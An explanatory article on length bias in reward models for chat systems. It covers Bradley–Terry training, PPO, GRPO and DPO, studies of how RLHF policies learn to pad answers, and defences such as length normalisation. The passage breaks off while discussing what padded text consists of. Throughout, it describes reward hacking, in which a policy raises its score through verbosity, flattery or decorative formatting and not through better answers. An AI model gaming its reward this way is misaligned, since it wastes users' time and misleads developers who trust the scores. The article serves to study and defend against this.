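# Length normalisation, repetition penalties and progress weighting as defences against padding in reward models for chat systems

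## What are reward models and padding, and what are the defences?

A reward model is a program, usually an adapted language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number rating the answer's quality. Developers use reward models to train chat systems. The chat model, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from people's judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

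Many reward models give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text adds nothing. This length bias makes it easy for the policy to earn reward by padding, which means adding text that doesn't make an answer more correct, complete or useful. Defences against padding change the score, the training loss or the way the policy generates text, so that padding no longer earns extra reward.

Not every chat system depends on a learned score, because a checker can test answers directly in mathematics and programming. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe such verifiable rewards as the present standard in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They still defend learned reward models for open-ended work such as counselling and fiction, where no program can check quality and a written marking scheme rewards only what its writers thought to include.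 Those tasks also have no natural length, which makes filler hard to tell from substance.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one won. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023), an early study of length in RLHF, took its labels from human judgements of answers to open questions, upvotes on Stack Exchange answers, and synthetic dialogues in which a language model was instructed to make the losing answer unhelpful. These labels don't include the reason an answer won. One annotator may choose the longer answer because it covers a case the shorter one misses, and another because it looks thorough, but the label is the same.

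The usual way of turning such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, every item has a hidden strength p greater than zero, and a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = eʳ, gives

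P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. They then score both answers in each pair and adjust the weights to reduce the average of

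loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same, 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Any feature that helps distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones will lower the loss, and length is a very easy feature to learn if the longer answer was chosen more often than not.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding five points to both scores leaves every probability unchanged, because the factor exp(5) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The amount added can vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt x, and proves that equivalent functions imply the same preferences between answers.

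Statisticians deal with this freedom by imposing a constraint, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero. According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), one such constraint determines the scores only if the comparisons connect all the items. Preference pairs only compare answers to the same prompt, so the data leave a separate free constant for each prompt. An answer that scores 2.0 is therefore not "twice as good" as one that scores 1.0, and a negative score need not mean a bad answer. The constant does not affect comparisons between answers to a single prompt, even if a defence subtracts something from their scores. If a defence divides the scores, however, the result depends on where zero lies.

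### From scores to a trained policy

The standard training objective is the average reward minus a KL penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here y is an answer that the policy π gives to the prompt x, and π₀ is the model from which training started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of π₀, and β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model scores most reliably, but it has no explicit term for length.

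Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the older of the two common algorithms for optimising this objective. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word), and every token carries a small KL penalty. A separate network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the difference between the reward received and the value model's prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion in the desired direction, it gets no further push from that batch of answers.

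*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value model. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt (64 in that paper), and the advantage of each answer is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average also removes the prompt's arbitrary constant. When each answer gets a single score, all of its tokens share one advantage, so a filler sentence in a high-scoring answer is reinforced as much as the sentence that earned the score. GRPO applies the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward. In the original version, the loss also divides by the answer's length, which has its own side effects. Both algorithms have many variants. For example, Baldo and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, and Lambert notes that many adaptations for training on verifiable rewards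 drop the KL penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, just as before. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy, the starting model and the preference pairs:

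loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]).

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with the largest adjustments for pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO has no explicit score to deduct a penalty from, so a defence against padding has to change either the pairs or the loss.

Best-of-N samples N answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score, without training the policy. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the selected answers, a procedure called rejection sampling. In either case, when answers are otherwise close, any bias in the reward model decides which one is selected, and a larger N means more candidates to select from.

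### Reward hacking, padding and useful length

All these methods optimise for a high score, which is only a proxy for what the developers want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective as r* and the proxy as r̃. They define reward hacking as optimisation that shifts the policy towards answers that maximise r̃ while r* gets worse. They count verbosity among its simplest forms, along with flattery and decorative formatting. These surface traits were correlated with good answers in the training data without making them good, and they are easier for the policy to produce than better reasoning.

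Padding may not always meet that definition. If filler leaves an answer exactly as useful as before, r* has not fallen. Baldo and colleagues use a broader definition, which also covers a policy that raises its score without improving the response. The broader definition suits padding better, though the strict one can also apply if the reader's time counts as part of quality. For measurement, however, Baldo and colleagues use the strict definition, diagnosing hacking when the reward model's score keeps rising while the score on an outside benchmark falls. That test would miss filler that does not lower the benchmark score.

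Padding also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that pads may earn high scores even on prompts it has never seen, because the fault is in the scoring. Training on more prompts will not fix that.

Length can also be useful. Singhal and colleagues allow that it may be legitimate to optimise for length, because a longer answer may carry more information. Lambert observes that average users often prefer longer, complete answers to terse ones, and adds that length can make an answer *feel* thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. A preference label mixes these two effects, so length bias has to be defined as the difference in score that length causes when the quality of the content stays the same. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which presents a benchmark of chatbot verbosity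 called YapBench, similarly separates out additional text that does not improve helpfulness.

It is hard in practice to lengthen a response while holding its content fixed. To produce padded text for tests, *One Bias After Another* (2026) has a language model rewrite a solution to at least two or three times its length, with more explanation and a thorough account of each step, while keeping the same answer. The added explanation is padding to someone who wants only the final figure, but it might help a pupil who could not follow the short version. Keeping the answer the same holds correctness fixed, but usefulness can still change because it depends on who is asking and why.

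### Three replies to one question

Suppose a user asks how to stop bread going stale, and the policy produces three replies. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Reply | Length | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 tokens | Keep the loaf wrapped at room temperature; freeze what you will not eat soon | 2.0 |
| B | 200 tokens | The same advice, with an introduction that restates the question and a closing summary | 2.4 |
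| C | 200 tokens | The same advice, then why the refrigerator makes bread stale faster and how to revive a stale loaf in the oven | 3.0 |

Replies A and B contain the same information, so B's lead of 0.4 over A is length bias. Replies B and C have the same length, so C's lead of 0.6 over B must come from its content. The reward model correctly ranks C first, but it ranks B, the padded reply, above A, the concise one. A good defence must rank C above A and A above B.

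Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model gives B a 60% chance of beating A. Optimisation amplifies this small error. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the odds of writing B instead of A grow by a factor of exp(0.4 / β), which is about 55 for β = 0.1. Real training may not reach that solution, but it pushes the odds in the same direction.

Sampling a better reply helps. If a GRPO group contains all three replies, the average score is 2.47 and both A and B fall below it, so the update discourages both, A more strongly. If the group contains only A and B, the average is 2.2 and the update encourages B. Best-of-N similarly returns C if it is among the samples, and B if the choice is between A and B.

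A defence that is too weak leaves B above A. Overcorrection occurs when the defence is so strong that A rises above C and the user loses the advice about the refrigerator. Another danger, which cannot be detected from the three scores, is bias substitution, in which the policy stops padding and begins to exploit some other surface feature, such as bold headings or a confident tone.

### Four families of defence

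*Subtracting for length* removes from the score either a fixed amount per token or an estimate of how much length contributed. It is applied either while the reward model is being trained or after it scores a response and before the policy is updated.

*Dividing by length* turns a quantity into an amount per token or step. It can be applied to the reward before the policy's update, the log-probabilities inside a DPO-style loss, or the training loss itself.

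*Penalising repetition* means either reducing the reward for repeated text during training or, when the finished model generates an answer, lowering the scores of tokens it has already used.

*Progress weighting* gives credit to each step or turn according to how far it advances the task, often using a process reward model, which scores the steps of an answer separately. It takes effect when the training algorithm distributes reward along the answer.

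## Why do reward models score longer answers higher?

Preference data favour longer answers only mildly. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer in a pair was also the preferred one for 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (their open questions), 59.6% in the Stack Exchange data and 63.1% in RLCD (their synthetic dialogues), compared with the 50% expected from picking at random.

The scores from the reward models they trained on these datasets correlate with length much more strongly than you would expect from those figures. For each prompt, they scored eight generated answers and computed the Pearson correlation between score and length, which is 1 when score rises with length in a straight line and 0 when the two have no linear relation.

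| Dataset | Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | Accuracy of the reward model | Average correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

WebGPT has the mildest imbalance but the highest correlation. Both can be true because correlation measures how consistently the score rises with length, not by how much. A reward model that had learned only a tiny bonus for length would show a correlation of 1. On WebGPT, the reward model beat the rule of always choosing the longer answer by only six percentage points, so its score contained little else that could mask the length bonus.

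The Bradley–Terry formula gives an idea of how small the bonus for length can be. If the only cue were which answer is longer, a reward model would minimise its loss on WebGPT by scoring the longer answer ln(0.557 / 0.443) = 0.23 points higher. On RLCD, the best gap would be 0.54 points.

### Hard pairs and easy pairs

To find out why the reward models learned so little besides length, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual preference pairs over five passes through the training data. After each pass they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's, a difference they call the model's confidence, and they averaged it over the last four passes. For most pairs the average was close to zero, meaning the model never learned to clearly distinguish the two answers.

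Singhal and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the reward model's confidence in the preferred answer and calculated how often the longer answer had won in each group. This share rose steadily with confidence. The longer answer had usually won in pairs the model got confidently right, while the shorter one had usually won in pairs it got confidently wrong. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT. They conclude that most preference labels are hard to learn from, and that a small set of easy pairs, which happen to favour longer answers, has an outsized influence on training.

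That explanation is plausible, but the grouping cannot prove it. Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred would be easy for any reward model that relied on length, whatever the reason, so the grouping would look the same. Another of their experiments suggests that the imbalance itself contributes. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, though on RLCD it only fell to 0.62. Model size seems to matter less, since a 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate than a 7-billion-parameter one.

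The direction of the effect also depends on the criterion used for labelling. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. They suggest that short answers, such as refusals, are often harmless. Reward models therefore learn whatever relation between length and preference the data contain, rather than favouring long text by default.

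### Two routes from length to the label

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, describe this as a problem of confounding. In their causal diagram, the prompt and the answer determine the true reward, but length is a nuisance variable that can become linked to the reward in two ways. Length may share a cause with quality, as when a writer who knows more also writes more, or annotators may bias the data by favouring longer text. In both cases, the reward model learns to base its score on length as well as on the prompt and answer.

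A held-out test set will not expose a reward model's reliance on length if it contains the same link between length and preference as the training data. The fault appears when reinforcement learning moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the data. Shen and colleagues scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, and found that scores rose strongly with length.

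The two routes need different remedies. If length merely accompanies quality, the labels are correct, but the reward model has wrongly learned to reward length itself. Data in which short, good answers beat long, poor ones could correct this. If length sways the annotators directly, the labels are wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, draw this second route as a direct arrow from length to the preference label. They argue that more data of the same kind cannot remove this error and may worsen the resulting reward hacking.

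Their paper also gives an exact definition of a reward model without length bias. Let T(z) be a prompt and answer as they would have been if the answer had length z. The reward model r is unbiased if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all lengths z and z′.

As they point out, T(z′) is very hard to obtain.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to construct answers that differ in length but not in meaning. Their causal diagram treats content and length as separate parts of an answer that influence each other. They had GPT-4o-mini change the length of answers with edits such as adding or deleting filler, and used a classifier to discard rewrites that changed the meaning. They then scored the original pairs and the rewrites with a reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B. If the model's ranking of a pair reversed in more than half of the comparisons, they counted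 the pair as length-biased.

Changing the length alone reversed the ranking in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4%), which the test therefore counted as length-biased. Kim and colleagues selected only pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, so this figure does not estimate the rate in preference data generally. Some of the reversals may be noise, since any rewording can tip a pair whose scores are almost equal.

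### The relation is not a straight line

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used the HH data to test whether every extra token adds about the same to the score, as a single correlation coefficient suggests. They trained a small neural network that took only an answer's token count and could learn a curve of any shape, so that its output correlated as strongly as possible with the reward model's score.

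The fitted curve rises almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then becomes much flatter and in some places slopes slightly downwards. Lengthening a two-sentence reply therefore tends to go with a much higher score, but lengthening a page of text may not raise it at all. A fixed deduction per token cannot match both parts of the curve.

In the same experiments, biased reward models were more accurate when the chosen answer was the longer one, as it was in 58% of the test pairs. An ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B ranked 80.7% of those pairs correctly, but only 56.9% of the pairs in which the shorter answer was chosen. The same kind of model built on Gemma 2 9B ranked 80.9% and 47.6% correctly, so it did worse than chance when the shorter answer was chosen. This difference isn't visible in the models' overall accuracy, which was 70.1% for the Qwen model and 66.4% for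 the Gemma model.

However, the curve could reflect better content as well as a bias towards length. A reply that grows from 20 tokens to 80 has often gained a reason, an example or a missing step, and a good reward model should score it higher. The curve would also flatten if answers tended to make their most useful points first.

### The case that length is a real preference

If people value complete answers, and complete answers take more words, an accurate reward model must give longer answers higher scores on average. A correlation of zero between length and score would suggest a fault in the model. Zhao and colleagues concede much of this, noting that users sometimes explicitly ask for detail and leaving open whether human preferences are independent of length.

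Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, develop the idea into a theory of what makes an answer win. They divide quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability is the probability that a judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, not on length. Information mass is the amount of information the answer contains given the question, estimated statistically by conditional entropy. It normally grows with length. On this account, longer answers win because they usually contain more information, not because of length itself.

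In a test of this theory, a GPT-4 model from November 2023 both wrote and judged the answers. An answer repeated three times, which is longer but contains no more information, lost to the original more often than it won. So did a "verbose" version full of broad, unrelated details, even though its measured information was about the same as the original's. When the model was asked simply for concise or detailed answers, with no instruction to make them worse, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones and the concise answers lost to them.

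Human raters agreed with that order. They preferred the concise version to GPT-4's ordinary answer 10.8% of the time, and the detailed version 61.6% of the time. Hu and colleagues also scored the three kinds of answer with ten reward models, and all ten gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise answers the lowest. Because human raters ranked the answers the same way, this ordering alone doesn't prove that the reward models are at fault, although Hu and colleagues present it as evidence of length bias. In nine of the ten models, the average score rose more from concise to ordinary answers than from ordinary to detailed ones, which fits the curve that Zhao and colleagues found.

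Hu and colleagues assume that the two parts can be added together, but their experiments vary one part at a time and don't test the sum. Entropy measures how much information a text contains, not whether the reader needs it. A request for a detailed answer can also add both useful explanation and padding. The experiments do show that crude padding loses, at least with this judge, but they cannot show that every extra sentence in a winning answer is useful.

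A more direct challenge comes from Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*. They object to the usual way of measuring length bias, which takes the average score of long answers and subtracts the average score of short ones. Long and short answers differ in many other respects, so the result combines the effect of length with the effect of everything that accompanies it. The objection applies to the correlations of Singhal and colleagues too, since eight answers to one prompt differ in content as well as in length. Reber and colleagues want the causal effect instead:

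average of [score of the long version − score of the short version],

where the two versions of each answer differ in length alone.

A language model can rewrite an answer to a different length, but it tends to make other changes too, such as correcting typing errors. One solution is to rewrite twice, turning a long answer into a short one and then back into a long one, and to compare the two rewrites. Both have passed through the same model, so its habitual corrections should cancel out. Researchers tested this by adding typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing the original reviews directly and rewriting them once both produced a false effect of the opening vowel on the score, while rewriting them twice gave an effect close to zero.

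The estimated effect of length on the scores of leading 2024 reward models was much smaller with the double rewrite than with the plain comparison. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

The conclusion assumes that the unwanted changes are the same whether a text is lengthened or shortened, and so cancel out. This may not hold, because a model asked to lengthen a text may add details, and one asked to shorten it may drop them. A small average effect also doesn't rule out padding, because a policy in training can find the kinds of extra text that earn the highest reward. Reber and colleagues say that the link between their measure and the behaviour of a trained model is unclear.

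### What people choose when the content stays the same

The dispute depends on whether people like the extra length itself, which none of these experiments establishes. Shen and colleagues assume that annotators tend to prefer longer text, but they do not test it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and used the double rewrite of Reber and colleagues to produce a longer and a shorter version of each answer. They instructed GPT-4o to change only the length. Three people judged each pair and had to write down their reasons.

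The human majority preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, while four reward models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, scored it higher in 60.1% on average. The models' average is not far above one half, which agrees with the claim of Reber and colleagues that the causal effect of length is modest. Still, the models favoured the longer version more often than not, whereas most raters preferred the shorter one.

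The study by Bharadwaj and colleagues is small, with 89 pairs left after removing ties and split votes, and an agreement rate of 72%. The rewriting also changed more than length. In their example, a plain sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a laborious one about "cardiovascular system functionality" that also mentions jogging, cycling and a daily half-hour of exercise. The raters may have disliked the stiff style more than the length. They also had to justify each choice, which may have made them read more carefully than annotators who only click on the better answer.

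Together with the results of Hu and colleagues, though, the study suggests that people choose longer answers when these contain more content, and tend to reject them when the added words contribute little. Part of the correlation between reward and length therefore reflects a real preference, and a reward model goes wrong when it also gives higher scores to answers whose extra length adds little content.

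Labels alone do not seem to explain the error. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the dataset used to train all four reward models. The correlation between length and preference was about the same in those pairs as among their own raters. They infer that reward models can turn weak patterns in the data into strong ones, as Singhal and colleagues had found two years earlier.

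### Human and machine annotators

Many preference labels now come from language models acting as judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their rewritten pairs to three such judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the five features in the study, the judges disagreed most with the human majority on length and vagueness. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger judges may do better.

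Machine judges favour detail about as much as people do. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 gave detailed answers a win rate of 65.8% and concise ones 16.0%, while people gave them 61.6% and 10.8%, a gap of about 50 points in both cases. Machine judges differ from people on fluent text that looks informative. They can reject a text pasted three times and still accept elaboration that a simple question does not need. When the question was whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a redundant answer of several hundred words, while the human raters chose a much shorter one.

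Human and machine annotators also introduce bias in different ways. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe human feedback as a compression of many people's varied values into one score. The score still reflects traits such as verbosity because they are easy to measure. With machine feedback, the reward model learns from another model's approximation of those values and inherits that model's blind spots. Some individual human errors cancel out in a large dataset because people differ, but a single model that labels every pair can repeat the same error throughout, which makes the error easier for a reward model to learn.

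A language model can introduce length bias even when no annotator, human or machine, compares the answers. RLCD, which was built this way, has the largest length imbalance of the three datasets Singhal and colleagues studied. The imbalance comes from how a language model writes when told to be unhelpful.

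## What does a chat model learn when its reward favours length?

Training a policy against a reward model can turn a small bonus for length into a large change in behaviour. We can calculate the size of this change from the KL-penalised objective.

### How much longer the answers become

As noted earlier, the best policy under that objective, here called π*, gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof. Some algebra turns the objective for any policy π into

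average of r − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = constant − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

Now suppose that the reward is r = q + aL. Here L is the answer's length in tokens, a is the bonus per token, and q is the value of the content, which for now has no connection with length. Suppose also that the lengths of the starting model's answers to a prompt roughly follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Multiplying that bell curve by the exponential weight gives

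exp(−(L − m)² / 2s²) × exp(aL / β).

Completing the square in the exponent turns this product into a constant times

exp(−(L − m − as²/β)² / 2s²),

which is the same bell curve moved to the right. The mean length therefore rises by

a × s² / β.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) derives the general version of this shift, for a reward that depends on several correlated features.

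With a bonus of a = 0.004 per token, a standard deviation of s = 50 tokens and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the average answer grows by 0.004 × 2,500 / 0.1 = 100 tokens. In the earlier example about bread, the same bonus gave the padded reply only a 60% chance of beating the concise one. After training, the average answer is two standard deviations longer than before, which makes it longer than about 98% of the starting model's answers. The extra 100 tokens add 0.4 points of reward and 0.2 points of KL penalty.

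Growth is proportional to the bonus and inversely proportional to β, so halving the KL penalty would add 200 tokens instead of 100. Growth is also proportional to the square of s. If the starting model's answers varied by only 25 tokens, the same bonus would add 25 tokens. Here s measures variation between answers to the same prompt, because the policy does not control which prompts it receives.

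Best-of-N has a similar effect. If length alone decided the score, the best of eight answers would be the longest. When lengths are normally distributed, the longest of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, or 71 tokens in this example.

### Where the calculation can fail

The formula assumes that every token adds the same amount to the reward. The curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted flattens after about 100 tokens, so answers should grow more slowly in practice beyond that length. Training may also stop well before the policy reaches the exact optimum.

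Content and length are rarely unrelated either. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that needs no bell curve. When the optimisation is weak, the average of any feature of the answers changes by approximately

Cov(feature, r) / β,

where Cov is the covariance among the starting model's answers to a prompt. For length, with r = q + aL, this becomes (as² + Cov(L, q)) / β. The second term is positive if the starting model's longer answers tend to have better content. Some growth in length is then a by-product of real improvement, and a rise in average length does not by itself prove padding.

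The same result applies to features that the reward model ignores. If the starting model's long answers often end with a summary, rewarding length will produce more summaries, even if the summaries themselves earn no reward.

Whether the KL penalty limits length also depends on the shape of the length distribution. In a normal distribution, very long answers are so rare that the penalty eventually outweighs the bonus. But if the frequency of long answers fell by only 2% with each extra token, the exponential weight in the example above, which grows by about 4% per token, would more than offset the decline. The optimum would then have no finite length, and only a cap on tokens would stop the growth. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a related failure, in which a KL penalty does not contain heavy-tailed reward errors.

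Developers also often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. If length alone earned reward, a target of K would allow s × √(2K) extra tokens, however small the bonus.

### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 by training policies against the reward models described in the previous section. They ran PPO on WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD with a KL penalty of 0.04, starting from Llama-7B models already fine-tuned on example answers to follow instructions. On 500 held-out prompts per dataset, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. DPO also lengthened answers, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack Exchange and 68 on RLCD.

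To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers from before and after PPO by length, in 20-token ranges. They calculated the change in average reward within each range, then averaged these changes, weighting each by the number of answers in that range. The result estimates how much the reward rose among answers of similar length.

| Dataset | Total gain in reward | Gain at similar length | Share not explained by length |
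|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. This estimate is fragile, as is the one for Stack Exchange, because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it, which left little to compare. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with policies trained under a KL penalty three times as strong, whose answers lengthened less on WebGPT. Length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, where only 15% and 19% came from other changes, compared with 57% on Stack Exchange. Stack Exchange may differ because its starting answers were already close to the token limit and had little room to grow.

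The grouping cannot separate filler from useful additions, so the percentages show how far the reward rose along with length but not how much of the new text was padding.

### A reward that looked only at length

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that took no account of content:

reward = 1 − |L / T − 1|.

The reward is highest when the length L equals a target T, and falls on either side of it. The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. A second version used the same formula without a KL penalty, and a third method sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. Language models acting as judges compared each method's answers with ordinary answers from the starting model. Each cell gives the win rate and the average length.

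| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58%, 230 tokens | 58%, 257 tokens | 63%, 94 tokens |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56%, 118 tokens | 59%, 252 tokens | 64%, 98 tokens |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53%, 167 tokens | 58%, 248 tokens | 51%, 163 tokens |
| Longest of eight samples | 48%, 141 tokens | 57%, 249 tokens | 52%, 117 tokens |

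The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. With 500 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the differences between the top two rows could be due to chance. On WebGPT, the learned reward led to answers almost twice as long as those from the length-only reward, but with no clear advantage in win rate.

The reward contained no information about content, yet it improved the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. A policy can reach a target length by repeating itself, but the starting model rarely writes that way, so doing it often incurs a large KL penalty. On WebGPT, raising the average length from 100 tokens to the target of 156 could increase the reward by only about 0.36. If one in a million of the starting model's answers were repetitive, a policy that always repeated itself would incur a KL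 penalty of at least 0.04 × ln(1,000,000) = 0.55, more than it could gain from the extra length. It would do better to write more description, which the starting model already does from time to time. The results fit this explanation, since removing the penalty reduced the win rate on RLCD from 64% to 51%.

The explanation is incomplete, though. In the exact solution, a reward based only on length leaves the relative probabilities of equally long answers unchanged, so the policy should write the same kind of long answers as the starting model. Choosing the longest of eight samples also produces such answers, yet it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that PPO must have changed something besides length, but did not identify what.

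Singhal and colleagues warn of another weakness, which is that their judges may themselves favour long answers. The judges were versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an older OpenAI model. If they do have this bias, the two rewards could have similar win rates just because both policies satisfied it. The Stack Exchange results fit this explanation, since all four methods produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57% to 59% of comparisons. On WebGPT and RLCD, however, the judges cannot simply have chosen the longer answer, because the two methods in the bottom rows wrote longer answers than the length-only policy and won less often. Later evaluations often use win rates that control for length.

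### Length growth with newer reward models

Reward models have improved since 2023, but policies trained on them can still learn to write much longer responses. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 reward model with 8 billion parameters. They tested the policies on two sets of open-ended chat prompts.

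| Policy | Benchmark | Average tokens, before and after | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,139 → 2,374 | 66.6 → 85.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,171 → 2,343 | 77.2 → 90.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval | 737 → 1,993 | 40.1 → 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval | 778 → 1,670 | 50.2 → 53.5 |

Answers at least doubled in length in every row. Arena-Hard-Auto scores also rose, so those rows alone do not show that the new text was filler. In a comparison run, Li and colleagues scaled the reward down for longer answers, and the 8B policy scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with an average of 1,178 tokens. The improvement therefore did not require the extra thousand tokens. On AlpacaEval, the smaller policy's answers became 2.7 times as long while its score fell.

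Answers can also grow when the reward comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and from 2,067 to 3,444 on HealthBench, a set of health questions. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had almost no relation to whether answers met the criteria that required something to be absent. A policy can meet criteria that require content by mentioning everything that might be on the list, but each additional claim may be wrong. The study reports these patterns as correlations and does not establish that the rubric caused the growth.

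Some newer reward models lean towards short answers on school mathematics problems. *One Bias After Another* tested whether reward models could choose the right answer when one answer was concise and the other verbose. Four newer models were correct in 75% to 85% of cases when the right answer was concise, but in only 56% to 71% when it was verbose. An older model, DeBERTa, did better when the right answer was verbose (83.7%) than when it was concise (49.5%).

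The bias can also be mild in open-ended tasks. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward across 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The highest-scoring answer was the longest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor in the reward model's choices.

That conclusion is compatible with large growth in training. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the result of Shapira and colleagues implies that length initially grows by about

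correlation × s × (standard deviation of the reward) / β.

All else equal, the correlation of 0.31 in *PIKA* pushes length upwards about 43% as strongly as the 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT. This comparison is rough because the *PIKA* figure pools answers to different prompts. Still, a factor that decides few choices can have a large effect when it influences every update in the same direction.

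### What the extra text consists of

Sample answers from Singhal and colleagues show how padding can damage an answer as well as lengthen it. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the WebGPT policy originally gave one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it gave a paragraph that added the discomfort of moving, the danger of falling, personal choice, medical conditions and possible treatments. The paragraph began by attributing the behaviour to muscle control but ended by attributing it mostly to choice and comfort.

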